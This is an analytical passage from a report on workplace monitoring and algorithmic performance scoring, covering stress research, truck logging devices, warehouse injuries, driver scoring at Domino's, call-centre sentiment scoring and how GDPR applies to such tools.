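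| Studies | Job satisfaction | Stress | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Laboratory | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Workplace | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| With feedback from the system | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Without feedback | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| With performance targets | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Without targets | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Workplace studies found a link between monitoring and stress, but laboratory studies did not. This is unsurprising, because laboratory tasks are short and don't affect anyone's job. In one experiment that Siegel and colleagues mention, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. Such studies can show that monitoring causes an immediate reaction, but they can't reproduce what workers experience when they are scored for months by an employer who could fire them.

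The feedback rows should worry anyone buying a coaching tool, because monitoring was correlated with stress (0.27) when the system gave people feedback, and there was no link when it didn't. One plausible reason is that workers can forget about a silent recorder, but a daily message reminds them of it. However, the split compares different studies, which may have differed in more than feedback. For example, the studies with feedback may be the ones from call centres, where the work is stressful anyway. The result is a good reason to measure stress when introducing a coaching tool, but it doesn't prove that feedback causes stress.

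Vendors could reply that many of these studies concern monitoring meant to catch workers out, whereas coaching is for their benefit, but researchers have hardly tested whether this difference matters. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) sorted studies by the purpose of the monitoring in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a preliminary version of the 2022 work with 17,512 people. Monitoring to judge performance was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20). Monitoring for development was associated with better ones (0.20), but this result rests on three samples and has an interval of −0.26 to 0.61. None of the developmental studies measured stress. For every other purpose with enough studies, the correlation with stress was between 0.15 and 0.19.

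The closest test since then is Siegel, König and Jörg's *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, a survey of fewer than 400 blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany. The researchers expected monitoring to be less stressful for workers who saw it as a way of helping them, whose supervisors involved them in decisions, or who had an influential works council, the elected body that represents employees. More monitoring went with more stress, but they found no sign that any of these conditions weakened the link. A survey of this size could have missed a modest protective effect. Still, employers have little research to cite for the claim that monitoring is less stressful when it is for coaching.

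Openness about monitoring has better support, at least for its effect on workers' attitudes. Ravid's 2022 analysis found that workers who understood how their employer monitored them, and how it would use the data, thought the arrangement fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs than workers who were told little. In the preliminary version of the analysis, however, stress rose regardless of the monitoring's characteristics.

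This research is dated. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled are from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986. They cover keystroke counts and supervisors listening in on calls, but very little software that scores every sentence. Scoring everything could be more stressful than occasional monitoring, because no part of the day goes unjudged, or less stressful, because one bad call counts for less. There aren't yet enough studies on that question to pool.

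### What workers say about being watched

Surveys are better than experiments at capturing long exposure to monitoring. In a 2024 survey of more than 3,500 workers in Canada, those who believed their employer was watching them reported more pressure and stress and less autonomy and privacy, according to Scientific American.

The loss of autonomy may help explain the stress. Siegel and colleagues cite a long-standing theory that demanding work does the most harm when people have little control over how they do it. A call agent whose software requires a set greeting, a set closing and a set number of seconds has less room to handle a difficult caller in their own way. Monitoring was also linked to a feeling that the employer had invaded one's privacy. This was the strongest link in Ravid's preliminary analysis (0.34), though only four samples measured it.

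The Canadian survey measured perceived surveillance, so it counted people as monitored if they wrongly thought their manager read their messages, and missed people whose employer read them secretly. People who are already unhappy at work may also be quicker to notice or resent monitoring. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations from a real effect of the monitoring.

*Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reaches broadly similar conclusions. GAO staff assessed the 122 studies, all published from 2020 to 2024, and interviewed people from 11 organisations: six research bodies, three advocacy groups and two security-industry trade associations. Of the 38 studies on mental health, eight found that constant surveillance did harm, and six found that a lack of openness did harm. Two found that workers felt safer when their employer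 monitored for safety.

GAO cautions that many of the studies it reviewed rely on self-reports, and that few use clinical measures or follow people over time. The evidence is therefore reasonably good that monitored workers report more strain, but weak on whether monitoring makes them ill.

### Experiments with explanations

In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (2024), the economists Namrata Kala and Elizabeth Lyons describe a randomised trial that separated monitoring from the reason given for it. According to UC San Diego, the trial involved 434 remote workers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and monitoring software tracked all of them at the start. Kala and Lyons sorted the workers into low and high performers, then randomly divided each set into three groups.

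All the low performers were told that they needed to improve. The researchers told one group that it had to keep the monitoring software on because its output was disappointing, let a second group switch the software off, and kept monitoring a third without saying that poor work was the reason. According to heise online's *Working from home*, the third group produced 17% less than the second.

All the high performers received praise. One group could switch the software off as a reward for good work, another had to keep it on, and a third could switch it off but got no explanation. Output fell by nearly 20% in the group that got no explanation, while the rewarded group did not slow down.

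The missing explanation is a more likely cause of the 20% fall than the absence of the software, because both groups were free of the software and only one slowed down. Scientific American, however, took the fall as a sign that the software had some benefits. Averaged over all the groups, monitoring had no significant effect on performance. Lyons concluded that employers would probably do better to spend the money on good managers.

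The explanations that worked in this trial told people that monitoring depended on how well they had performed. That is evaluative use, however a manager phrases it, so the trial doesn't show that calling a tool "coaching" would have the same benefit. The trial also had only about 70 people in each of its six groups, if the groups were equal in size. Its participants were freelancers working at home, whose situation differs from that of cashiers with a shift manager nearby.

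In another experiment with remote workers, monitoring reduced average performance, according to the University of Fribourg's summary, *Working Paper 522 is out now* (2021). Performance fell mainly on challenging tasks, and most among people who were motivated by the work itself. Monitoring also made workers more alike and left fewer high performers, which fits the gas mechanic's phrase "conform, not excel".

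Some workplace studies link closer monitoring to better performance. In one of the two field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, employees who were assessed more often had better call-quality scores. The study was observational, and because the scores came from the same kind of monitoring, employees may have learned what the assessors wanted. In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang randomly varied how closely a Chinese car manufacturer monitored its new employees. The monitoring was in person, not electronic. Managers rated the closely monitored employees' performance higher, but more of those employees quit. An employer that looks only at the people who stay would see the higher ratings but miss the cost of replacing those who quit.

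### Truck drivers and electronic logs

Trucking is the clearest example of monitoring that changed behaviour but may still have failed. US rules let truck drivers drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, after which they must take at least 10 hours off. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) gives an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes involve tired drivers.

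Truck drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could falsify. From 18 December 2017, the government required nearly all heavy trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. It expected the change to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this with data from millions of roadside inspections and from crash records between January 2017 and September 2018. Eight large haulage firms had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate barely affected them. The researchers compared changes at smaller firms with changes at these eight.

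After the federal government required monitoring devices in trucks, violations of the limits on drivers' hours fell by 43% at firms with a single truck, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But the same firms had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The researchers think drivers who could no longer exceed the hours limits hurried to cover the same distance in less time.

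The electronic logging mandate's effect on truck crashes is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reported that crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% at firms with two to 20 trucks. Scientific American wrote that monitored drivers were more likely to crash. The published abstract says only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms "and may have increased". Crashes are much rarer than violations, so changes in them are harder to detect, and anything that affected small firms differently in 2018, such as a change in the freight they carried, would distort the comparison.

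Extra crashes caused by hurrying could cancel the devices' benefit. Suppose tired drivers cause 20% of crashes and the devices prevent a quarter of those, which would cut the total by 5%. If hurrying increased the other 80% by a little over 6%, the total would be back where it started.

The devices recorded only hours, so drivers could make up the lost time in ways they did not record. A camera that records the driving itself leaves less room for this, and in the NIOSH trial, cameras combined with coaching reduced risky driving. A fleet manager should therefore ask which risks a tool does not record and track those separately.

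### Pace and injuries in warehouses

Warehouse monitoring could injure people by making them work faster or skip rest. Seven of the 11 organisations GAO interviewed said productivity monitoring may push workers to speed up and so raise their risk of injury. One researcher told GAO that older workers who need frequent breaks for their health may skip them to avoid being flagged by the software as unproductive. Amazon's time-off-task measure would give these workers a reason to skip breaks.

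GAO found only four studies in which digital surveillance increased the risk of injury. One is a general literature review, and another reviews research on tiredness among taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The other two cover fatigue sensors for construction workers and injuries among New York's delivery gig workers, so none of the four measured injuries in warehouses. GAO had also concluded in a 2024 report on warehouses and delivery companies that injury rates can rise when employers use surveillance tools to push people to work faster.

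The best-known figures are injury rates at Amazon, which disputes them. The Senate committee staff who described its productivity measures also calculated that its US warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses of at least 1,000 employees, where recorded injury rates are higher.

Amazon employs a large share of the workers in that category, so the comparison is partly between Amazon and itself. For example, if a company employs 80% of the workers in a category and has 6.5 injuries per 100 workers, while everyone else has 5, the category average is 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2. The company's rate is then only 0.3 above the average, though it is 1.5 above everyone else's. Allowing for size is reasonable, but a fairer benchmark would be large warehouses that Amazon does not run.

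The committee described Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study from 2020 that linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon says another of its teams reviewed the analysis and found it invalid.

Even an agreed injury rate would not show how many of the injuries come from monitoring. Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, shift lengths, staff turnover and how diligently they record minor injuries. A better test would change one thing at a time. For example, a company could keep the scanners running at a random half of its sites but stop disciplining people there for slow rates, then compare injuries over the next year. If injuries fell, the quota would be the cause rather than the scanner. Regulators and unions could ask for such a trial, since the company already holds the data.

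### Monitoring that protects people

Monitoring is easiest to justify when it warns people of danger. Eight of the organisations GAO interviewed said safety monitoring can reduce injuries. One researcher described wearable devices that alert assembly-line workers when their heart rate is too high and they should take a break. Other devices can warn oil and gas workers about chemicals or extreme heat.

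Of the 36 studies on physical health that GAO reviewed, 13 found that digital surveillance can decrease the risk of injury and four found an increase. The benefit is less clear than it looks from these counts, because two studies appear in both groups. Many of the 13 also tested whether a sensor works, such as a wristband that detects unsafe behaviour on building sites, but a sensor prevents an injury only if somebody acts on its warning.

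The most dramatic claim for fatigue detection comes from an Australian mining company, which found that headbands tracking workers' brainwaves helped cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero, according to Scientific American. Few measurements are more intrusive, but a drowsy mine truck driver can kill people, so many workers might accept the headbands. However, the figure is the company's own, and serious accidents are so rare that a drop could be due to chance. A site that averages two a year will have none in about 14% of years. Data from several mines over several years would be more convincing, especially if some mines got the headbands later than others.

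A fatigue alarm also conflicts with a productivity score, because it signals the worker to stop. Workers who lose pay or fall behind a target when they stop have a reason to ignore the alarm or wear the device incorrectly. A buyer can check what happens in the ten minutes after an alert, including whether the break is paid and whether the system leaves that time out of the worker's rate. If the alert goes on the worker's record, workers will try to hide their fatigue.

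### Measuring the strain in one workplace

Settings vary so much that an employer cannot infer its own staff's stress from a pooled average, and a small employer would struggle to measure it. The rule for sizing a trial, about 16 × (s ÷ d)² workers in each group, also works for stress surveys. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, which takes roughly 330 workers in each group to detect. A correlation of 0.27, as in the studies with feedback, takes about 50. So if a call centre with 60 staff reports "no significant increase in stress" after introducing a tool, that is very weak evidence that stress did not rise.

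A larger employer can pool data from its sites, and should introduce the tool at some later than others. The first survey has to come before recording starts, because nobody can reconstruct the starting level afterwards. Repeating it after one month, six months and a year would show whether people get used to the tool. Staff may not be frank in a survey run by the employer that is scoring them, so a union or an outside researcher should collect the answers and release only group results. Resignations, sickness absence and injuries are also worth tracking, since they do not depend on survey answers.

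## Finding out whether scores decide pay, discipline and dismissal

Monitoring is hardest on people when they can lose money or their job over a bad score, and employers are not always clear about whether they can. Co-op Legal Services, for instance, said its call-scoring system does not make the decisions, but that could be true even if a manager looks at the percentage before every appraisal. Finding out how a score is used means learning who sees it, what it triggers and who can overrule it.

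### Working backwards from the consequences

The quickest way to find out is usually to look for the score in the records of past decisions. An auditor or a union representative can ask for the paperwork for the last 20 written warnings, the last few dismissals and the last bonus calculation. If the score appears there, the employer is using the tool to evaluate people, however its policy describes the tool.

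Managers may rely on a score without citing it, so the pattern of decisions is also evidence. Suppose a delivery firm describes a driving score of 85 as "a guide for coaching". Over a year, 14 of the 20 drivers who averaged 80 to 84 received a warning, but only one of the 20 who averaged 85 to 89 did. Drivers just above and just below 85 drive almost equally well, so such a sharp difference suggests that managers treat 85 as a cutoff. A gradual rise in warnings as scores fall would be harder to interpret, because low scorers may also have more complaints and collisions.

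How often managers overturn fails can also show whether they review them properly. In the illustrative audit of call scoring, reviewers rejected 10 of the 18 fails that the software gave on one criterion. If managers at that firm overturn only one fail in a hundred, they are not really checking. A low overturn rate is reassuring only if an audit has found that the fails are mostly right.

### Drivosity at a Texas Domino's

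A Domino's in North Texas asked Corrin Kearney, who had started there as a delivery driver a few months earlier, to install an app on their phone and keep it open during shifts. The app uses technology from Drivosity, which sells driver monitoring to fast-food chains. In *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, Waite (2026) reported Kearney's account of what followed.

The app scores each trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and a leaderboard in the store shows the scores to the whole crew. According to Kearney, the store expects drivers to stay above 85. Managers write up drivers who fall below that, and those drivers eventually lose access to the Domino's system. "Drivosity can effectively fire people," Kearney said.

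Kearney is a driver captain, who works under the rule and also applies it by writing up other drivers. Kearney has found that drivers can lose points for braking suddenly to avoid a collision or accelerating hard to merge onto a highway, but still has to write them up. Kearney seems to have no power to set the score aside, so the process falls short of human review even though a person issues the write-up.

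A driver in this position would need to know whether the 85 threshold applies to each trip or to an average. If 18 of a driver's 20 trips score 95 and the other two score 60, the average is 91.5, which passes, but a per-trip rule would produce two write-ups. The driver would also need to know how many low scores lead to a lockout, whether a manager or the software imposes it, and who can restore access.

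This is one worker's account of one store, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity responded to Waite's requests for comment. Wilkins and QSR Web published similar stories within days, but both relied on the same reporting, so they do not corroborate the worker's account. Other Drivosity customers may set a different threshold, or none.

Drivosity, the vendor, presents the score quite differently, promising drivers feedback, coaching and "friendly competition". Its *For Drivers* says the technology doesn't need personal phones, because the company usually builds its tracker into the illuminated sign on the car roof. Kearney's store, however, used an app on the driver's own phone. Drivosity may sell both arrangements, but drivers have reason to care which one they get, because they take their phones home after the shift.

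#### Timing the walk to the car

A separate feature, HustleTime, times the parts of a delivery when the car is not on the road. Waite says it measures how long employees take to walk from the store to the car, hand over the pizza, and walk back. In Drivosity's promotional videos, franchise owners and managers praise its ability to track workers to the second.

Drivosity defines the three measures a little more broadly. "Seatbelt time" runs from accepting a delivery to leaving the store, "at-the-door time" is the time at the customer's location, and "lot time" is how long the driver takes to get back into the store and check in. Drivers have only partial control over these moments, though the company says they control them. A customer on the fourth floor may take two minutes to answer the door, and a driver who accepts an order before the food is boxed adds to their seatbelt time while waiting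 for the kitchen.

The two scores also conflict, because the driving score penalises speed while HustleTime rewards it. Drivosity replies that aggressive driving saves only about 90 seconds on a delivery, so drivers do better to save time elsewhere. It quotes a Papa John's driver who says, "I don't feel rushed", though the company chose that testimonial and it concerns driving. Drivosity's reasoning is sound for time on the road, but a driver who is worried about the clock can still slip on an icy path while walking.

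#### What a leaderboard adds

Kearney's store used both a threshold and a leaderboard, but they treat drivers differently. Everyone can score above 85, but somebody always comes last on a leaderboard. If ten equally good drivers have weekly scores that differ only by luck, each has a 10% chance of coming last in any week and about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of coming last at least once in 12 weeks. A manager who speaks to whoever is last each week will have spoken to most of the crew by then, for no good reason.

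Leaderboards also show scores to everyone who walks past the screen, not just the manager. That can change behaviour without any formal penalty, as it did among the gas mechanics who saw each other's figures. Vendors nonetheless sell rankings as a coaching aid. Work Truck's *Linxup Adds Configurable Driver Safety Score and Leaderboard for Fleet Coaching* (2026) describes a product that ranks drivers daily so that managers can coach them and track improvement from month to month. A coach needs to know what a driver did wrong and whether the driver is improving, which doesn't require showing the driver's rank to colleagues.

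### Bonuses in British call centres

A score that changes a bonus can be harder to recognise as discipline than a written warning, as Pannini and Benassi found in British call centres. Over a year, they surveyed and interviewed workplace representatives in telecoms and finance, including union representatives from eight centres. Their November 2025 survey covered more than 700 workers, and 81.3% of agents in it were constantly recorded.

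The representatives said that sentiment-related measures could affect up to 40% of an agent's variable pay. For an agent who earns £1,900 a month plus up to £300 in variable pay, that is up to £120, or about 5% of the month's total. That is still enough to worry someone on a call-centre wage, particularly if it depends on software's estimate of a customer's mood.

The two headline figures shouldn't be combined, because they come from different parts of the research. The survey measured how common constant recording is, while the 40% is a maximum from the interviews. Many of the recorded agents may have a smaller bonus at stake, or none.

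Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. They could not see the scoring criteria, so they didn't know why they had lost marks or how to improve. This undermines the scores' usefulness for coaching as much as their fairness.

In some of the centres, employees could ask a manager to review calls with negative scores, but in others such a review was hard to get. Many managers had a limited understanding of the algorithms behind the evaluations. A manager can judge a call without understanding the algorithm, but needs the recording, time to listen to it and permission to change the score.

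Workers appeared to feel less negative about the tools where they could more easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Pannini and Benassi treat the ability to correct mistakes as a key factor in whether workers think the system is fair. They may well be right, but centres that allow appeals may also have better managers or stronger unions, either of which could improve attitudes by itself. Researchers could test this by introducing appeals at some centres before others and comparing how attitudes change.

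Other interviews suggest that management matters at least as much as software. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on 34 interviews with call-centre workers at BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance, 22 in Britain and 12 in Greece. The workers had many concerns about new technology, but they tended to attribute them to the company's culture, its business model and their relationships with managers. The interviews date from 2022 and early 2023, before language models became common in call scoring, and the researchers found many of the BT interviewees through the union. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that a better tool will fix a bad workplace.

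### Managers who can clear the record

Unlike many of the British agents, Amazon's warehouse workers have managers who routinely correct the data. Cheon and Erickson call these managers "context probers" because, when the numbers look odd, they ask what happened and decide whether to excuse it. One worker called explaining a gap to them "bridging dead time".

Workers who miss the expected rate can face discipline up to dismissal. One interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant "instant termination". Another described being asked to explain 20 minutes of inactivity. Managers sometimes believed the explanation and sometimes gave a verbal warning, which they could escalate. A third said that reaching 99.6% of the rate counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse.

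Human review in these buildings does correct real errors. One worker's record wrongly showed an hour-long break, but it went no further because she got on well with her managers. She said it could cause problems for other people. Managers need discretion because the system makes errors, but that discretion makes the outcome depend on who the worker knows. An employer can check for this by comparing how often each manager excuses similar gaps, and whom they excuse.

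The people who review workers also have numbers to meet. A worker who had helped to run the picking process said the job taught her to stop thinking of everyone as a person, because she was calculating how to get through the day's volume. On busy days she would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget to say hello.

Cheon and Erickson recruited all 16 interviewees from online communities of Amazon workers, and most were in their twenties. Many people they approached refused, often citing a non-disclosure agreement. The interviews are good evidence of how managers use the scores in 16 buildings, but they can't show how often a warning is unfair.

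### An AI that phones low-rated workers

At Job&Talent, a staffing company, a person gives the score and software does the coaching, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A manager rates a worker out of five stars in the company's app, and the worker gets the rating immediately. Anyone whose overall rating is below three then gets a phone call from Maria, an AI caller that gives feedback and encouragement.

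Watson reports in *How our AI performance coach boosted workforce performance by 55%* that the average rating among 316 workers at five US logistics and warehousing companies rose from 2.85 to 4.43 stars in six weeks. The 55% in the title is the increase in that average. Watson writes for Job&Talent, and the figures are Job&Talent's own.

The ratings are weak evidence that anyone worked better. Each one is a manager's opinion, with no outside measure, such as packing errors or items per hour, to check it against. Managers who learn that two stars will set off a phone call may start giving three, out of kindness or to avoid an argument. Low-rated workers may also have left during the six weeks. Watson gives no comparison group, so we can't tell how much ratings would have risen without the calls.

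A phone call is milder than a lockout, and a worker whose manager never explains anything might welcome it. But Watson's claim that every worker gets fair treatment "with no bias" covers only the call. If a manager rates someone unfairly, Maria will keep phoning that person. A worker would also want to know whether the rating affects who gets the next shift or placement, and how to dispute it with the manager who gave it.

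### Pace, discretion and bargaining power

Unions and other critics argue that scores speed up work. Vendors largely agree, but call it productivity. Drivosity claims its product leads to "up to 12-24%" more deliveries per hour. For a driver who makes three deliveries an hour, that would cut the average time per delivery from 20 minutes to about 16 to 18. The company cites no study to support the figure.

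Whether workers resent having to speed up depends partly on who gains. Delivery drivers earn tips, so more deliveries can mean more money, as Drivosity points out. A warehouse picker on an hourly wage gets nothing for going faster except a more secure job. One Amazon worker said the 15-minute break counted in the rate, so people had to work harder afterwards to make up the time. Inland Empire Labor and Community Center's *AI Workplace Surveillance* reports similar complaints of quota pressure and fear of discipline from logistics workers elsewhere in California's warehouse industry. Such complaints don't show how much of the effect is due to the monitoring and how much to the quota.

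The argument about discretion is that a score leaves workers less room to use their judgement, as in Kearney's example of sudden braking. Public sector union representatives made broader complaints to Wales TUC, the Welsh arm of Britain's union federation. They said AI was deskilling workers and sometimes led to them being "managed out" of their jobs. These complaints came from a single workshop with experienced representatives, so they show what those representatives fear and have seen, but not how common it is.

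Warehouse workers regain some discretion through what they call tricks. A picker can collect a pile of chocolate bars first to raise the rate, which leaves more time for a heavy popcorn machine later. Pickers who dislike their assigned route log out for five minutes so that the system gives it to someone else, whose numbers then get worse. The tricks give workers back a sense of control, but most of them still help them meet the rate. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who observed that factory workers made a game of beating their quotas and ended up producing more for the company.

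Individual scoring might also weaken workers' bargaining power, because workers competing on a leaderboard have less reason to act together and the employer holds all the data. Cheon and Erickson found little evidence of collective action against the tracking. They suggest that individual metrics may contribute, but also that Amazon closely monitors and thwarts attempts to organise, so the scores may not be the main cause. Rosenblum describes Amazon delivery drivers who are fighting their monitoring, so scored workers can still organise.

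The better-supported part of the argument is that workers know little about the system. A 2024 Communication Workers Union survey of members in telecoms and financial services, reported in the union's *T&FS*, found that 87% did not know what data their employer collected about them, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked. Another figure, that 79.3% were unaware of new technology and of their ability to challenge it, is hard to interpret because it combines two questions. Pannini and Benassi add that employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt AI, when little was left to negotiate about pay or discipline.

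Unions with some leverage win more protections. In March 2025 the Italian communications union SLC-CGIL signed an agreement with Konecta Italia, an outsourcing company, that included safeguards against surveillance. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* credits Italy's sector-level bargaining and its laws requiring negotiation over new technology. The account comes from union officials, who were less confident about protecting members from job losses and from the use of their data to train AI. According to an interview published by Canada's DeGroote School of Business, call-centre staff who work from home hesitate to strike because they value the arrangement, but unions still win limits on monitoring and protection from arbitrary dismissal.

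### When another company keeps the score

Kearney said that drivers lose access to the Domino's system. The business that employs a driver may not own the chain's system, so a franchise manager can truthfully tell a worker that the software comes from the brand, and the brand can truthfully say that it does not employ the worker.

Domino's pizza checker shows how data can move between the two. A camera checks each pizza and alerts the store manager to a fault. The manager can override the alert, but the system logs it and sends everything to head office, which scores each store and decides where to direct training. Harvard's *The Secret Surveillance Sauce to Domino Pizza’s Success* described the system when it was in 850 stores in Australia and New Zealand. The score is for the store, but a franchisee with a low score has a reason to find out who made the pizzas. A manager may also hesitate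 to override an alert if head office can count the overrides.

Staffing firms and contractors create the same problem. A warehouse manager rates workers in Job&Talent's app, so the staffing company holds ratings that its client gave. Some of the Teleperformance workers whom Dencik and colleagues interviewed served customers of a large bank, and the bank can press for standards that its own staff don't have to meet. Wilkins notes that Amazon monitors its delivery contractors much as Drivosity's customers monitor their drivers.

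A brand has a legitimate interest in safe drivers and decent pizza, and its involvement doesn't make the scores wrong. But it does mean that a worker representative who negotiates only with the direct employer may win a promise the employer cannot keep. The representative needs to know which company stores the score, which sets the threshold, which can unlock an account, and whether a low score follows a worker to another store.

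### How the employers' case holds up

Employers can reasonably argue that these tools apply one standard to everyone, limit the power of arbitrary supervisors, show early who needs help and make good work visible. They could check each claim using counts from their own records.

| Employer's claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | How often each manager acts on the same score |
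| Earlier help | Days from a worker's first low score to the first coaching session, and to the first warning |
| Recognition | Workers who gained something from a high score, against those who lost something from a low one |
| Protection from false complaints | Complaints that the data disproved, and whether the worker could get the data |

The strongest argument for scoring in call centres is consistency, because when every call is scored, an agent's result no longer depends on which calls happen to be reviewed. But the evidence from Pannini and Benassi also shows that agents can be treated inconsistently after scoring, when one centre lets them appeal and another doesn't. In the Texas case, every driver was held to the same standard, but it took no account of the road. An article published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, advises companies to factor in weather and traffic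 and to use transparent data. It also quotes an executive at Geotab, a telematics vendor, who says well-designed scorecards encourage good habits instead of punishing people. By that advice, the store Kearney describes was using its tool badly.

The warehouse interviews are evidence against the claim that software curbs arbitrary supervisors, because managers there decided which gaps to forgive. Still, Dencik's interviewees mostly blamed managers and company culture for their problems, and a worker with a hostile manager may be better off having a record. Drivosity says some managers found that more than half of public complaints about reckless delivery drivers were unfounded, and that its data can clear the driver. This helps drivers if they can get the data even when a manager would rather not look at it.

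An employer can hardly claim that it scores workers to help them early if it sends a warning before offering any coaching. Analyzing calls at scale makes recurring problems and training needs easier to spot, according to Pannini and Benassi, and Maria phones workers without waiting for an annual review. In Texas, however, a low score led to a write-up and, in Kearney's account, eventually to a lockout.

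Safety is the best reason to score drivers, but the published claims are hard to rely on. In *Domino's Franchise Reports Huge Reduction in Auto Incidents* (PR Newswire, 2019), Team Cowabunga, a franchisee with 113 stores, announced that driver safety incidents had fallen by 69% after it adopted Drivosity in 2018. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and in the NIOSH trial risky driving also declined among drivers who received no feedback.

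Even if incidents really fell, it would still be unclear how the tool achieved this. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 drivers cause 30% of its incidents. If the firm dismisses those ten and hires ten who drive like the other 90, incidents fall by about 22% although no driver has learned anything. The public is safer, which is a fair argument for using the tool to evaluate drivers, but the firm should then describe it as a way to decide whom to keep.

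Recognition for safe driving has some substance. Telematics Wire's *Drivosity celebrates 5 years of driver recognition, announces next-gen certified excellence program* (2025), a company press release, says that thousands of drivers have earned its certificate for safe driving. One Domino's driver quoted on Drivosity's website aims for 100 on every trip and is proud of getting it. Drivosity planned to add levels in 2026 that also reward efficiency, so a scheme that began with safety would also cover the pace of work. A certificate costs the employer little, and a driver may reasonably compare it with what happens after a score of 84.

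## Checking a tool against European and British law

In the EU and Britain, several laws help determine whether an employer may turn a score into a warning. A hypothetical company has 100 call agents in Dortmund and 100 in Leeds. It wants software that records and transcribes every call, then uses a language model to mark the transcript against 40 criteria and label the agent's words as positive or negative. Team managers would see every mark. The vendor also offers an optional module that rates how each agent's voice sounds. The company describes all of this as coaching.

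A compliance officer would start with data protection law, which applies to the tool whether or not it uses AI. In Dortmund, the relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Leeds comes under the UK GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU and has since amended.

### Finding a lawful basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases for using personal data, and an employer needs at least one. One of them is consent, which must be freely given and which people can withdraw at any time. An agent who worries that refusing will look like hiding something is not free to refuse. For this reason, the EU's data protection regulators concluded in a 2017 opinion (*WP29 opinion on data processing at work*, reproduced by GDPR-Text) that consent will rarely justify monitoring staff. Consent is also impractical, because if 12 of the Dortmund agents withdrew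 it, the company would have to stop scoring them and could not penalise them for withdrawing. Consent suits optional extras, such as practice with a simulated customer.

Two other legal bases cover only part of what the tool does. An employer can process data that the employment contract requires, such as hours and pay, but it doesn't need to score every sentence to employ a call agent. Some financial firms have a legal duty to record certain calls, which justifies keeping the recordings but not grading the agent.

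That usually leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis. The employer has to name a real interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the workers' interests and rights. Necessity is the hardest to show for a tool that scores everything. If call scores vary as much as in the earlier example, the average of a random 50 calls a month has a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with 1.1 for all 200. An employer that only wants a fair average for coaching would struggle to explain why it needs the other 150. An employer that wants to catch dangerous advice before a customer acts on it has a much better argument for scoring every call, because a sample of 50 would miss about three-quarters of the cases.

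The purpose an employer writes down affects how much data it may collect. Workers can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds or needs the data for a legal claim.

### Purpose, quantity and the impact assessment

Under the GDPR, an employer that collected scores for coaching can use them for something else only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, or if workers consent or a specific law allows it. Compatibility depends partly on the link between the purposes, what workers would reasonably expect and the consequences for them. All three factors weigh against using coaching scores to dismiss someone. The employer could declare both coaching and discipline as purposes from the start, but it would then have to justify the monitoring as a disciplinary system to its staff, and possibly to a regulator.

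The company must also limit how much data it collects. An agent who takes 200 calls a month would generate 8,000 marks, and the 100 agents in Dortmund would generate 800,000. The company needs a reason for each kind of data it collects, each group of people who can see the data, and how long it keeps the data.

Before recording begins, the company has to tell agents what data it will collect, why, on what legal basis, who will receive the data and how long the company will keep it. Customers need a notice too, because their voices are on the same recordings.

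A data protection impact assessment is compulsory when processing is likely to put people at high risk. The regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs, two of which are normally enough to require an assessment. The hypothetical tool shows at least three, because it scores people, monitors them systematically and is used on employees, whom the guidance counts as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them. The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary, set out the risks and explain how the company will reduce them. Where appropriate, the company must ask workers or their representatives for their views. If the risk remains high, it must consult the regulator before starting the processing.

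The results of an accuracy audit belong in this assessment. A company that knows its software wrongly fails Scottish agents twice as often as others has identified a risk, and has to say what it will do about it. It makes sense to finish the assessment before signing the contract, while the company can still decide not to buy the software.

### Access rights and automated decisions

An agent can ask for a copy of their personal data and should normally get it within a month, or three if the request is complex. In a 2017 case about an exam candidate, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. On the same reasoning, an agent can ask for the marks, the model's stated reasons and the manager's notes, although the employer may have to remove details about customers. Workers probably seldom use this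 right, since hardly any in the Communication Workers Union survey had looked into how a technology at work operated. Twenty agents who made requests together could compare their marks and might find a pattern that no single record would reveal.

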